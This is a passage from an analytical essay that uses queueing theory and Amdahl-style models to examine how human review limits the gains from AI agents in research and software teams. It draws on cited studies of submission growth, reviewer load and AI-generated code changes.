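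These figures imply that the average rework takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Out of 100 AI-assisted tasks, 85 take half an hour each and the other 15 take about 2 hours and 50 minutes each. Those 15 tasks take up half the team's time.

### The variance wedge

If the team handles every task the same way, the formula for its average wait becomes

W_q = λτ²(1 + c²) ÷ [2C(C − λτ)]

with either the manual or the AI-assisted values of τ and c². The term τ²(1 + c²) is the average of the squared task times. The term C − λτ is the spare capacity, which rises whenever AI saves time on average. AI therefore shortens the wait only if

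τ_A²(1 + c_A²)/(C − λτ_A) < τ_H²(1 + c_H²)/(C − λτ_H)

Squaring gives long tasks much more weight. A 2.8-hour task is less than six times as long as a half-hour task, but its squared time is about 32 times as large. In the example, the average squared time rises from 1.10 by hand to 1.63 with AI, even though the average time falls. The resulting waits are as follows.

| Tasks arriving per hour | Utilisation by hand | Utilisation with AI | Wait by hand | Wait with AI |
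|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 42.5% | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 76% | 65% | 1.74 hours | 1.75 hours |
| 0.9 | 90% | 76.5% | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |

Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between average work and average wait the *variance wedge*. At 0.5 tasks an hour, AI reduces the average work per task by 15% but lengthens the average wait by almost 30%. The team has plenty of slack at that rate, so the saved time does little to shorten the wait, while an occasional long repair still delays the tasks behind it. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the saved time outweighs the delays from long repairs, and AI shortens the wait.

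In this model, the wait is shortest when either all of the tasks or none of them go to AI. As the share sent to AI grows, the average task time and the average squared time both change linearly, so the wait either falls throughout or rises throughout. This depends on the tasks being alike, as Bartolucci and Vivo point out, and a group that knew which tasks AI handles badly would do better to keep those for people.

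In this example, any disadvantage of the AI route is small when human work is counted as well as the wait. At 0.5 tasks an hour, work and waiting together take 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 hours with AI. The AI route is never more than about 75 seconds slower overall, whatever the arrival rate.

Rarer errors that take longer to repair would make it much larger. Suppose errors escape in only 2% of tasks but each takes 17.5 hours to repair. The average human time is still 0.85 hours, but the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour is 2.9 hours, compared with 0.55 hours by hand. Doing the work by hand gives shorter waits until the team is about 97% busy. This case probably resembles research more closely than the original example, at least where other people build on a result before anyone finds the mistake.

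In this model, longer reviews can also shorten the queue. In the original example, if six more minutes per review cut the share of escaped errors from 15% to 10%, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would drop from 0.71 to 0.57 hours. Busy reviewers are unlikely to spend the extra six minutes, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can be rational for them to check less as the queue grows.

### When AI can rescue an overloaded queue

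If the tasks would take more hours by hand than the team has, the manual queue grows without limit. AI can stabilise it only if

r + p(r) × μ_R < τ_H

In words, review plus expected rework must take less human time than doing the task by hand. The speed at which AI produces the draft does not appear in the condition at all. The team must also send enough of its tasks to AI. The minimum share is

x_c = (λτ_H − C) ÷ [λ(τ_H − τ_A)]

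If 1.1 tasks arrived each hour in the example, the manual team would be at 110% of capacity and would have to send at least 61% of its tasks to AI to keep up. Sending all of them would reduce utilisation to 93.5%, with an average wait of almost 14 hours. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, the team would be overloaded even if it sent every task to AI.

The condition is easy to misapply by counting the wrong people's hours. In the example group, a result took ten human hours before agents, eight to generate and two to review, and now takes only the two hours of review. Agents have therefore saved none of the reviewers' time, which is the time that is scarce. A group can also make the opposite mistake and leave out hours that should count. If another team or readers have to deal with errors that review missed, the group's own records will understate the human time the AI route takes.

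### How well the model fits real reviewing

Bartolucci and Vivo chose the numbers in their example for illustration and did not fit them to data. They say the squared variation of AI-assisted work is the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare events that may be discovered long after the review. If each task had a 2% chance of a serious error, a group that logged 50 tasks would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none.

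Some field data weakly match the model's mix of many quick tasks and few slow ones. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,707 code changes by AI agents. Developers merged 28.3% of them within a minute, while others needed long exchanges of comments. But nearly all the merges within a minute came from one agent, Codex, and such a fast merge can hardly include a half-hour review. The study also measured effort by counting reviews and comments instead of hours, and it covered work before the merge, whereas the model's rework comes from errors that reviewers have already missed.

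Studies disagree on whether agents' changes take longer to merge than human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports a lower median time for agents' changes in every month observed. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports a longer median for agents' changes, and slightly more discussion. The lower median in the first study may partly reflect missing reviews, since that study also found that agents' changes were less likely to be reviewed. In any case, the effect of variance on waiting comes from rare long tasks, which can greatly change the average wait without moving the median.

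The single-server assumption probably exaggerates the wedge, because a long repair that would stop the only server occupies just one of four reviewers. A standard approximation for several servers multiplies the wait for exponential task times by (1 + c_s²)/2. If four reviewers each supply a quarter of the capacity in the example, the average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour is about 0.19 hours by hand and 0.18 with AI, so the wedge disappears. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that real teams have layers and suggest modelling junior and senior reviewers separately. The single-server assumption may be realistic where one senior person handles all the difficult cases.

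The formula also treats a review and any later rework as one uninterrupted block. If the rework came back as a separate job at a random time, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would be about 0.55 hours per visit, the same as by hand, but 15% of tasks would wait twice.

The assumption that AI does not change the number of arrivals is harder to defend. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) covers two open-source projects for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. In vLLM, merged changes rose from 38 a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026, though the study cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. The median time to merge in the later period was still only about a day, so review capacity must have grown or reviews must have become shorter. The slowest tenth of merged changes took at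 least 16.8 days, which is 16 times the median. If merge times were exponentially distributed, the ratio would be 3.3. Merge times include authors' revisions, so these figures do not measure the variability of review itself.

Researchers dispute the evidence that language models help scientists produce more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who adopted language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. They dated adoption from the first paper in which they detected AI use. RITM, a research centre at Université Paris-Saclay, summarises a reply by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, who show that this method produces apparent gains even if AI has no effect. Scientists are more likely to have a paper flagged for AI use in months when they publish a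 lot, so the method tends to date adoption to those months.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, AI saves 15% of the human time per task, so a rise of about 18% in arrivals cancels the saving. Even the low estimate, a 23.7% rise, would reverse the benefit. If a team that received 0.5 tasks an hour switched to AI and arrivals then rose by 23.7%, its average wait would go from 0.55 to 1.06 hours. With a rise of 89.3%, the wait would be 3.9 hours.

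Long waits can also change the number of arrivals. Sunar and colleagues model customers who check the queue's length before deciding whether to join, and authors who did the same would keep waits down without added capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo note that long waits could equally lengthen the queue, for instance if people tired of waiting submit the same request again. In the example group, arrivals rose from 16 to 60 a week, so long queues would have to deter authors very strongly to keep waits down.

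## When the backlog never clears

The formulas for average waits do not apply when results arrive faster than reviewers can check them. With agents, the example group reviews 20 results a week while its backlog grows by 40, so after ten weeks 400 are waiting. If reviewers take results in order of arrival, a result that arrives then will wait 20 weeks. After half a year, a new result will wait a year.

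In general, if the overload began t weeks ago, a new arrival will wait

wait = (ρ − 1) × t

where ρ is again utilisation as a fraction. At 300% utilisation, the wait is always twice as long as the overload has lasted. Chance matters much less than it did near full load. Over ten weeks it typically moves the backlog by about 28 results in either direction, while the steady excess adds 400.

The order in which reviewers take results changes which ones wait, but not how many. If reviewers always took the newest result first, about a third of results would get a quick decision and the rest would never get one.

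The backlog also outlasts its cause. If the group switched off its agents after ten weeks and went back to producing 16 results a week, reviewers would have time for only four results from the backlog each week, so clearing all 400 would take 100 weeks. Even if the group stopped producing results altogether, reviewers would need 20 weeks to catch up.

### How returned work overloads a stable queue

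A group can become overloaded without generating anything more. Suppose that a share q of all reviews lead to another review of the same result, because the author revises it and sends it back. Each new result then needs, on average,

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

reviews. If q is a quarter, that is 1.33 reviews per result. Before it used agents, the example group produced 16 results a week, which would then need 21.3 reviews. It can do 20.

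The table shows the effect of smaller shares, with the same pooled reviewers and exponential review times as before.

| Share of reviews that lead to another | Reviews needed per week | Utilisation | Average wait before each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 80% | 0.2 weeks |
| 10% | 17.8 | 89% | 0.4 weeks |
| 15% | 18.8 | 94% | 0.8 weeks |
| 19% | 19.8 | 99% | 4 weeks |
| 25% | 21.3 | 107% | grows without limit |

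The queue becomes unstable when 20% of reviewed results come back for another review, because the group has 20% spare capacity when none do. Reviewers reject 60% of what they review, so the queue would reach that point if authors resubmitted one in three rejected results.

The calculation assumes that a repeat review takes as long as the first. If the same reviewer needed only one hour for the second review, a return rate of 25% would put utilisation at 93%, and the queue would stay stable. A paper sent to a different journal rarely gets a shorter review, because its new reviewers start from the beginning.

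In the group with agents, returns make an existing overload worse. If a quarter of the 20 weekly reviews sent results back, five results would rejoin the queue each week, and the backlog would grow by 45 a week instead of 40. Agents may also raise the return rate, since revising a rejected result takes an author very little effort when an agent does the work.

### Resubmission in a simulated research community

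*Science Utopia* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a research community in which language models play the researchers, reviewers and funders. Each simulated year, researchers choose a direction, pick a real arXiv paper to stand in for their own work, and submit it to a conference. Three reviewers score it from its title, abstract and topics, and the conference accepts the fixed share of submissions with the highest average scores. Researchers use up their budgets on research and resubmission, and leave when they run out.

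One experiment ran four versions of a community of about 300 researchers for ten years. Each year, two versions added newcomers equal to 10% of the initial population. Two versions let authors resubmit rejected papers.

| Version | Submissions in year 10 | Active researchers | Reviews per active researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 193 | 257 | 2.25 |
| Population growth only | 364 | 527 | 2.07 |
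| Resubmission only | 489 | 221 | 6.64 |
| Both | 867 | 475 | 5.48 |

Population growth nearly doubled submissions without increasing the workload per researcher. Resubmission almost tripled that workload, mainly because submissions rose to 2.5 times their previous number, and partly because fewer researchers remained to review them. With resubmission only, the community was handling 2.78 submissions for every new paper by year ten. The formula above gives the same multiplier when 64% of reviews lead to another review.

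The finding about population growth is weaker than it looks. The workload figure counts every active researcher as a reviewer, including people who have just arrived, so growth could hardly have raised it. The finding about resubmission depends on how persistent authors are. In the version with resubmission only, authors resubmitted 84% of rejected papers, and human authors might resubmit more or less often. Jin and colleagues also ran each version only once, so an unknown share of the differences between versions is due to chance.

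A separate pair of runs compared a constant acceptance rate of 30% with one that fell from 28% to 20.3%, as it did at ACL, a large conference on language processing, between 2016 and 2025. Authors wrote almost the same number of new papers in both runs (1,706 and 1,741), but the falling rate led to 14% more reviewing. A conference that accepts fewer papers may therefore increase its own future reviewing load, or that of other conferences.

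### Journals that reject more papers without review

Journals can keep the queue for reviewers from growing endlessly by having editors reject more papers at a glance, a practice called desk rejection. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated this response over six years for 30,000 business-school academics and 100 journals in three tiers. Each academic writes about two papers a year and submits them to the top tier first. A paper moves down a tier if reviewers reject it or if three journals in the same tier desk-reject it.

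When submissions rise by a factor L, the model raises the desk-rejection rate from its original value p₀ to

p(L) = 1 − (1 − p₀)/L

so that about the same number of papers should reach reviewers. The average academic's accepted papers over six years then fall as follows.

| Submissions relative to today | Desk rejection, top tier | Desk rejection, bottom tier | Accepted papers per academic |
|---|---|---|---|
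| 1× | 70% | 30% | 4.55 |
| 2× | 85% | 65% | 3.54 |
| 5× | 94% | 86% | 1.95 |
| 10× | 97% | 93% | 1.08 |

In another scenario, a tenth of the academics use AI to write 20 papers a year each. They average 35 accepted papers, while the average for everyone else drops to 3.53.

But in the scenario with early adopters, the total number of papers the model's journals accept rises by 48%, from 136,350 to about 201,000, instead of staying constant. The formula accounts for the extra new papers but not for the extra attempts that desk rejection causes. Authors immediately send desk-rejected papers to another journal, and some of those papers are accepted. If acceptances had stayed constant, a tenfold rise in submissions would have cut the average academic's total to a tenth, or about 0.46 papers, instead of to 1.08.

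Desk rejections in the same scenario rise from about 850,000 to 3.1 million, although the number of new papers only about doubles. Jiang assumes that each desk rejection still takes nine days because editors will probably adopt AI tools. Without such tools, the queue would probably move from reviewers to editors. Jiang describes the results as upper-bound scenarios, not forecasts.

### Why compound growth overtakes linear growth

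The example group's load jumped all at once. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers a review system that still has spare capacity but whose load grows by a constant percentage each year. Load is the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, so it can grow through either. Capacity grows by a constant amount each year, as it does when an institution hires and trains a few more reviewers annually:

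load: W(t) = W₀(1 + g)ᵗ

capacity: C(t) = C₀(1 + at)

Here g is the annual growth rate of load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the starting capacity. The initial slack, s = C₀/W₀, is greater than 1. Naito's proposition is that load eventually exceeds capacity for any positive g, however large s and a are.

To prove it, Naito takes logarithms and defines

f(t) = t ln(1 + g) − ln s − ln(1 + at)

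which is positive exactly when load exceeds capacity. At the start f equals −ln s, which is negative. The first term then grows in proportion to time, while the last grows only logarithmically, so f must eventually become positive. Its graph also curves upwards or is straight, so it crosses zero only once, and capacity never catches up again.

Before it used agents, the example group had a slack of 20/16, or 1.25. If its load had grown by 30% a year without any hiring, it would have reached full capacity in about ten months. If it had added one reviewer a year, it would have reached full capacity in about three years. By year ten it would have had 14 reviewers and needed 44.

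Naito calls the mathematics elementary. It matters in practice because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight without specifying how oversight capacity should keep pace with the volume of work.

### How much time each remedy buys

Naito derives three corollaries, which are simplest when capacity is otherwise fixed. Multiplying capacity by κ postpones overload by

ln κ ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity therefore buys 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in load is equivalent to multiplying capacity by 20, and it buys 11.4 years.

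Lowering the growth rate from g to g′ instead multiplies the remaining time by

ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(1 + g′)

Cutting growth in the demand for review from 30% to 15% multiplies the time until overload by 1.9, and cutting it to 5% multiplies that time by 5.4. If growth stops while reviewers still have spare capacity, they never become overloaded.

The third corollary covers capacity that also compounds, at a rate h. Load then overtakes it only if g is greater than h.

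How these remedies compare depends on how much slack there is. The table gives the years until overload for two starting points, assuming load grows 30% a year unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | Starting at 80% utilisation | Starting at 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Double capacity | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Cut load by 95% permanently | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lower growth to 15% | 1.6 | 9.9 |
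| Lower growth to 5% | 4.6 | 28.4 |
| Stop growth | never overloaded | never overloaded |

When a review system has plenty of spare capacity, lowering the growth rate delays overload far longer than adding capacity does. Near full load, it may delay overload less than adding capacity, because slower growth multiplies the time remaining and little time remains. Halving growth from 30% beats doubling capacity only if the system starts below about 45% utilisation. Naito's simulations assume starting utilisation between 10% and 50%, which favours lowering growth. A review system that people already complain about probably has much less spare capacity.

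Doubling capacity is still only a temporary remedy. At 30% growth, a group would have to double it again every 2.6 years, and after four doublings the example group would need 64 reviewers. Naito therefore proposes a cap on the load admitted to review. The cap doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the share of submissions admitted would halve every 2.6 years at the same growth rate.

A group that is already overloaded needs more than slower growth in its load. The example group with agents would stay at 300% utilisation even if its load stopped growing. To get down to 100%, it would have to cut its load by two-thirds or triple its capacity.

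### Whether load keeps compounding

Submissions to the largest machine-learning conferences have grown faster than Naito's proposition requires. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. They grew about 24% a year up to 2025, then 42% in the following year. ICLR, another of these conferences, counted 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 (ICLR, 2026), and Arbuzov and colleagues report that the 2027 conference looks set to exceed 60,000. As with the journals' figures, resubmitted papers can appear in more than one count.

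Growth at arXiv has also accelerated. Monthly submissions rose from roughly 9,900 in September 2016 to 40,400 in September 2026, according to arXiv figures relayed in *No. 028*, a newsletter issue on AI in science (Torres, 2026). Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, writes that submissions doubled in the last two years of that period. That implies growth of about 41% a year, compared with about 9% a year in the preceding eight years. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month but still received 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

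Other fields have seen less growth. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that AI writing had spread to 25–50% of economics working papers by summer 2026. The number of working papers has risen substantially, but he finds that growth varies across outlets and that the rise in submissions to conferences and journals is "less dramatic".

There are also reasons to expect submission growth to slow. A researcher can adopt AI only once, and Naito acknowledges that the productivity gains reported by Kusumegi and colleagues are one-time increases. His assumption that submissions grow by 10–27% a year applies while adoption is spreading, and later growth would have to come from better tools or more authors. He also assumes, without direct evidence, that reviewer time per submission grows by 10–40% a year. Under these assumptions, a system that only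 adds reviewers becomes overloaded after a median of five years.

A heavy review load can also drive authors away, which reduces the load. In a larger pair of runs by Jin and colleagues, with 1,202 researchers and no newcomers, the community with resubmission needed 5,904 reviews in year six but only 3,660 in year ten. By then, almost half the researchers had run out of resources and left. The load was still more than twice that of the community without resubmission, which needed 1,608 reviews in year ten.

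A slowdown helps only if it comes before load passes capacity, or if capacity then has time to catch up. Suppose the example group continues to receive 60 results a week and adds one reviewer a year. Capacity would take eight years to match arrivals, and by then about 8,300 results would be waiting. Clearing them would take another eight years of hiring at the same pace.

### Whether capacity must grow linearly

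Naito's proposition fails if capacity can compound as fast as load. More authors could mean more reviewers, as in Jin and colleagues' simulation. Arbuzov and colleagues propose to guarantee this by requiring each submission to name one of its authors as a reviewer of other papers. They assume these reviewers would judge papers about as well as today's reviewers do, which nobody has measured.

A growing field gains potential reviewers, but not necessarily expert ones. In a post on its 2027 submission policies, ICLR argues that a stable field should end up with enough qualified reviewers, but a field with many more newcomers than experts may not. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on the reviewing committee, so they increased the reviewing load without supplying any reviewers.

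AI mainly raises the number of papers per researcher, which is harder to match with more reviewing. If every author submits twice as many papers, a rule requiring authors to supply one reviewer per paper doubles the reviewing each author owes. In 2026, ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. At the same ratio of reviewers to submissions, 60,000 submissions would need about 55,000 reviewers. With no increase in reviewers, each would have to write about 13 reviews.

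Review capacity could also compound if reviews got faster every year, but there is a limit to how fast a person can review. To offset 30% annual growth in submissions, the time per review would have to fall by 23% every year. A two-hour review would shrink to 32 minutes after five years and to less than nine minutes after ten. AI reviewers could remove this limit only if the person responsible for the decision did not have to repeat the AI's work.

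Computer-checked proofs come closest to meeting that condition, because a proof checker's capacity grows with computing power. Naito excludes these proofs from his argument and says the argument would lose its force if machines could verify a growing share of submissions. For most experiment reports and papers, a person still has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

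## How much faster the whole line can go

If agents make generation faster but review takes as long as before, a group's overall speedup is limited, even if it keeps its review queue under control. Amdahl's law gives the limit, which depends on whether people who used to generate results can review them instead. For the example group, the two limits differ by a factor of four.

### Amdahl's formula

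Suppose a result takes T hours of human time, and a share f of that time goes to work that does not get faster. Agents make the rest k times faster. The first part still takes fT hours and the rest now takes (1 − f)T/k. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = T ÷ [fT + (1 − f)T/k] = 1 ÷ [f + (1 − f)/k]

As k grows, (1 − f)/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/f, the Amdahl ceiling.

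Before it used agents, the example group spent eight hours generating each result and two hours reviewing it. Review was therefore 20% of human time, so the ceiling on the speedup is a factor of 5. The last column of the table shows what happens if an agent's result takes three hours to review.

| Generation | Human hours per result | Speedup | Speedup with 3-hour reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
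| 10 times faster | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| No human time at all | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |

Making generation 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises the group's output by only about a third. An extra hour of review per result matters more. The group would produce more with agents that are ten times faster and whose results take two hours to review than with agents that need no human time for generation but whose results take three hours to review.

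### When reviewers are a separate group

The ceiling of 5 applies only if all human hours are interchangeable. The group's 16 weekly results used to take 160 hours, which is enough time to review 80 results at two hours per review. But 128 of those hours belonged to people who generated results. If those people cannot review, the group has only its four reviewers' 40 hours, so it can review 20 results a week, 1.25 times the original 16.

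This second ceiling is the reciprocal of the reviewers' utilisation before agents arrived (1 ÷ 0.8), and it doesn't depend on how long generation used to take. Longer reviews are also a bigger problem here. If agents' results took three hours each to review, 40 hours of reviewing would cover only 13.3 results a week, and the group would get less done than before it had agents. With interchangeable staff, it could still more than triple its output.

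Many groups fall between the two. Suppose that directing the agents takes a tenth of the old generating time, or 0.8 hours per result. The 60 results that the agents generate each week then need 48 hours of direction and 120 hours of review, which add up to the 168 hours the group has. If everyone can both direct agents and review, the group could keep up with its agents and review 3.75 times as many results as before. This is slightly higher than the 3.6 in the table because it also includes the reviewers' 8 idle hours. If only a quarter of the old generating hours could go to review, the group would manage 36 results a week, or 2.25 times as many as before.

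A small software team whose members all write code and read each other's changes is close to the first case. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing code themselves. A journal that needs specialist referees, or a laboratory where one senior scientist approves everything, is closer to the second. Agents there mostly free the time of students and junior staff, who cannot yet take responsibility for the decision. Some of these people will become reviewers in a few years, so the lower ceiling applies mainly in the short run.

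The team's output depends as much on how people use the time they save as on what work they are able to do. If engineers who could review use that time to start more agents, the team will finish no more work than if its reviewers were a separate group.

### The novelty bottleneck

Review isn't the only work that agents leave to people. Somebody also has to tell the agents what to do and correct their mistakes. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as E small decisions, of which a share ν (nu) are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably guess what the person wants. Human effort is then

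H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The four terms in brackets are the human effort per decision needed to specify what is novel, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces an agent can handle. A task twice as large therefore takes twice the human effort, however capable the agent is. If making one decision by hand takes one unit of effort, the speedup is 1 divided by the sum in brackets. With a perfect agent, only the novelty term ν remains, so it limits the speedup as f does in Amdahl's law.

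In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and the agent gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones. Human effort is 0.84 units per decision, 16% less than without the agent. A stronger agent gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right and catches four-fifths of its own errors, which reduces human effort to 0.36 units, a speedup of about 2.8. The speedup can't exceed 3.3, because people must still specify the novel 30%. When 80% of decisions are novel, human effort with the weaker agent is 1.99 units, so people would save time by doing the work themselves.

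Liang chose these costs, so the simulations only illustrate the formula. They also determine which human task becomes the bottleneck. Specifying a novel decision costs one unit, while verifying a decision costs 0.05 units or less. Of the 0.36 units that remain with the stronger agent, 0.30 are specification and only 0.02 are verification. In the example group, by contrast, telling agents what to do takes little time and checking their results takes a lot. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably varies by field. With computer-checked proofs, the verification term nearly disappears, but someone still has to state the right theorem.

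Human effort can also grow more slowly than the task if one high-level instruction settles many decisions, or if the agent learns what the person wants as it works. Liang thinks this learning is the most likely reason the model would fail.

The model also separates the speed of a single project from the number of projects that an organisation completes. With n people on a project, Liang's formula for its calendar time is

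time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

Here c is the human effort per decision, β is the effort of coordinating people, and γτ is the effort of integrating their output, which rises with agent speed τ. In Liang's example, agents that cut the work tenfold reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the project still takes 55% as long as before. The original 100 people could form five or six such teams and finish about ten times as many projects a year, if the teams did not need to coordinate with one another. A field whose projects depend on each other's results would gain much less.

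Liang applies the same reasoning to a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If a tenth of scientific work consists of insights that must come one after another, the maximum speedup is tenfold, and a century of progress would take at least ten years. Finishing in five years would require that share to be at most a twentieth. Both shares are assumptions, and the forecast depends on them.

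### The human-bottleneck bound

Amdahl's formula treats generation and review as ingredients that the group must combine in fixed proportions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a model of AI research in which a large amount of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks, and L human researchers do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily tasks can replace one another. It is zero if they cannot do so at all, and the model keeps it below 1. Even with unlimited AI labour,

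research output ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

To derive this, let r be the work done on one task. The model sums r^((σ − 1)/σ) over all tasks and raises the result to the power σ/(σ − 1). The first exponent is negative, so tasks that receive unlimited AI labour contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves only the human tasks. If all L researchers move to these, each human task receives L/(1 − α) of work, and substituting this into the sum gives the bound.

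Without AI, the same researchers produce L, so dividing the bound by L gives the maximum speedup. When σ is zero, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling with f = 1 − α. Larger values of σ raise the ceiling steeply.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 366 |

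Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the main value, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling with 80% automation would be about 13,000. These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour. Research output in the model also cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, so a laboratory with a fixed number of processors might never get near the higher figures.

Like Amdahl's ceiling of 5, the bound assumes that people can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If they could not, the exponent would be σ/(1 − σ) instead of 1/(1 − σ). With 80% automation and σ at 0.61, the ceiling would fall from 62 to 12. With σ at zero, it would fall to 1, which means no gain. The example group speeds up by a factor of 1.25 in that case only because its reviewers had spare time.

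A shortage of review fits σ = 0 if every result needs a person's decision and the group counts accepted results, because extra experiments cannot replace a missing decision. If the group instead cares about how much it learns, extra experiments can replace some review. For example, a reviewer has fewer doubts to resolve about an experiment repeated with twenty random seeds than about one run once.

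### What Anthropic's code output implies about substitution

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic to estimate how easily coding and other research work can replace each other. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the two kinds of work had to stay in fixed proportion, researchers could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it, so they could use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise is far above this limit, which is Amdahl's ceiling again.

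Kwa then works out what other values of σ would require. At 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times faster, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. At 0.5, coding would be 23 times faster and take 17% of their time. He considers anything more extreme than the 0.5 case implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as useful as the old. Three-quarters of the code would have to add nothing for the eightfold rise to shrink to twofold. Kwa thinks extra length is plausibly part of the explanation. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable tasks. The middle of that range would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, which is still too large to fit fixed proportions. But researchers may also write code they barely need because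 writing it has become so easy. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

His estimate of σ covers coding and everything else researchers do, so it is weak evidence about review in particular. A laboratory could have many uses for extra analysis scripts and still need a person to decide on every change to its main codebase separately.

### Whether the human share will shrink

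Amdahl's formula treats f as fixed, but AI keeps taking over more kinds of work. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. Each time that length doubles, which has happened roughly every 131 days since 2023, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If review shrank at this rate, the example group's human share would fall from 20% to 8% after one doubling and to 3.2% after two, in under nine months. The Amdahl ceiling would rise from 5 to 12.5 and then to about 31.

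There is good reason to doubt that review will follow this pattern. The estimate assumes that AI takes over short tasks before long ones. A review in the example group takes only two hours, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete software tasks that take people 12 hours. If length were all that mattered, AI would have taken over review some time ago. People still do it because somebody has to answer for the decision, and better AI doesn't automatically change that. But AI can shorten the work behind each decision. If good tools cut a review from two hours to one, the group's ceiling would double.

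Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI research if automation advances quickly enough. They call their evidence indirect and note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress. They add that removing human bottlenecks would leave others, such as limited computing power and training runs that can last three months or more.

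### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson argued that Amdahl had assumed the wrong use for a faster computer. People seldom run the same problem in less time, he said, and usually run a larger problem in the same time. If the unaccelerated part takes a share s of the time after the speedup, the computer does

s + (1 − s)k

times as much work as before. This has no ceiling as k grows.

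Suppose agents made generation ten times as productive, but the example group still spent eight hours generating each result and two reviewing it. Each result would then contain work that used to take 80 hours, and the group would do 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much work. It would still produce only 16 results a week, and at an acceptance share of 40%, reviewers would still accept 6.4 of them. Even if the additional work made every result good enough to accept, accepted output would rise only 2.5-fold.

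Gustafson's argument therefore applies to research if results can become larger or more thorough without taking longer to review. An experiment that covers a hundred settings instead of ten may need little extra review if a single chart shows the outcome. But a code change ten times as long usually takes longer to read. Liang expects agents to help people get through more routine problems in the same time, but not to speed up the discovery of new ideas in the same way.

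Faster generation also leads people to take on work they would otherwise leave undone. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but the company would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so it would be misleading to count those years as time saved.

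The same effect may partly explain a gap in people's own estimates of how AI has changed their work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI made participants three times as fast but increased the value they produced by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

### Why later steps of automation pay more

Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that each further step of automation brings a larger speedup than the one before. In the example group, if staff can both generate and review, cutting reviews from two hours to one before agents arrived would have reduced the time per result from ten hours to nine, raising output by 11%. Once agents do all the generating, saving that hour doubles output. If a separate group does the reviewing, saving the hour would have added nothing before agents, because the reviewers already had time to spare, but afterwards it would again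 double output.

This follows from Amdahl's law, and it helps explain why companies feel growing pressure to remove human review. But the calculation leaves out the errors that the hour of review was meant to catch. If a shorter review misses more of them, repairing them will use up some of the gain. The last human tasks may also be the hardest to automate, and cutting review time further stops helping once review is no longer the constraint.

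### METR's estimate for Anthropic

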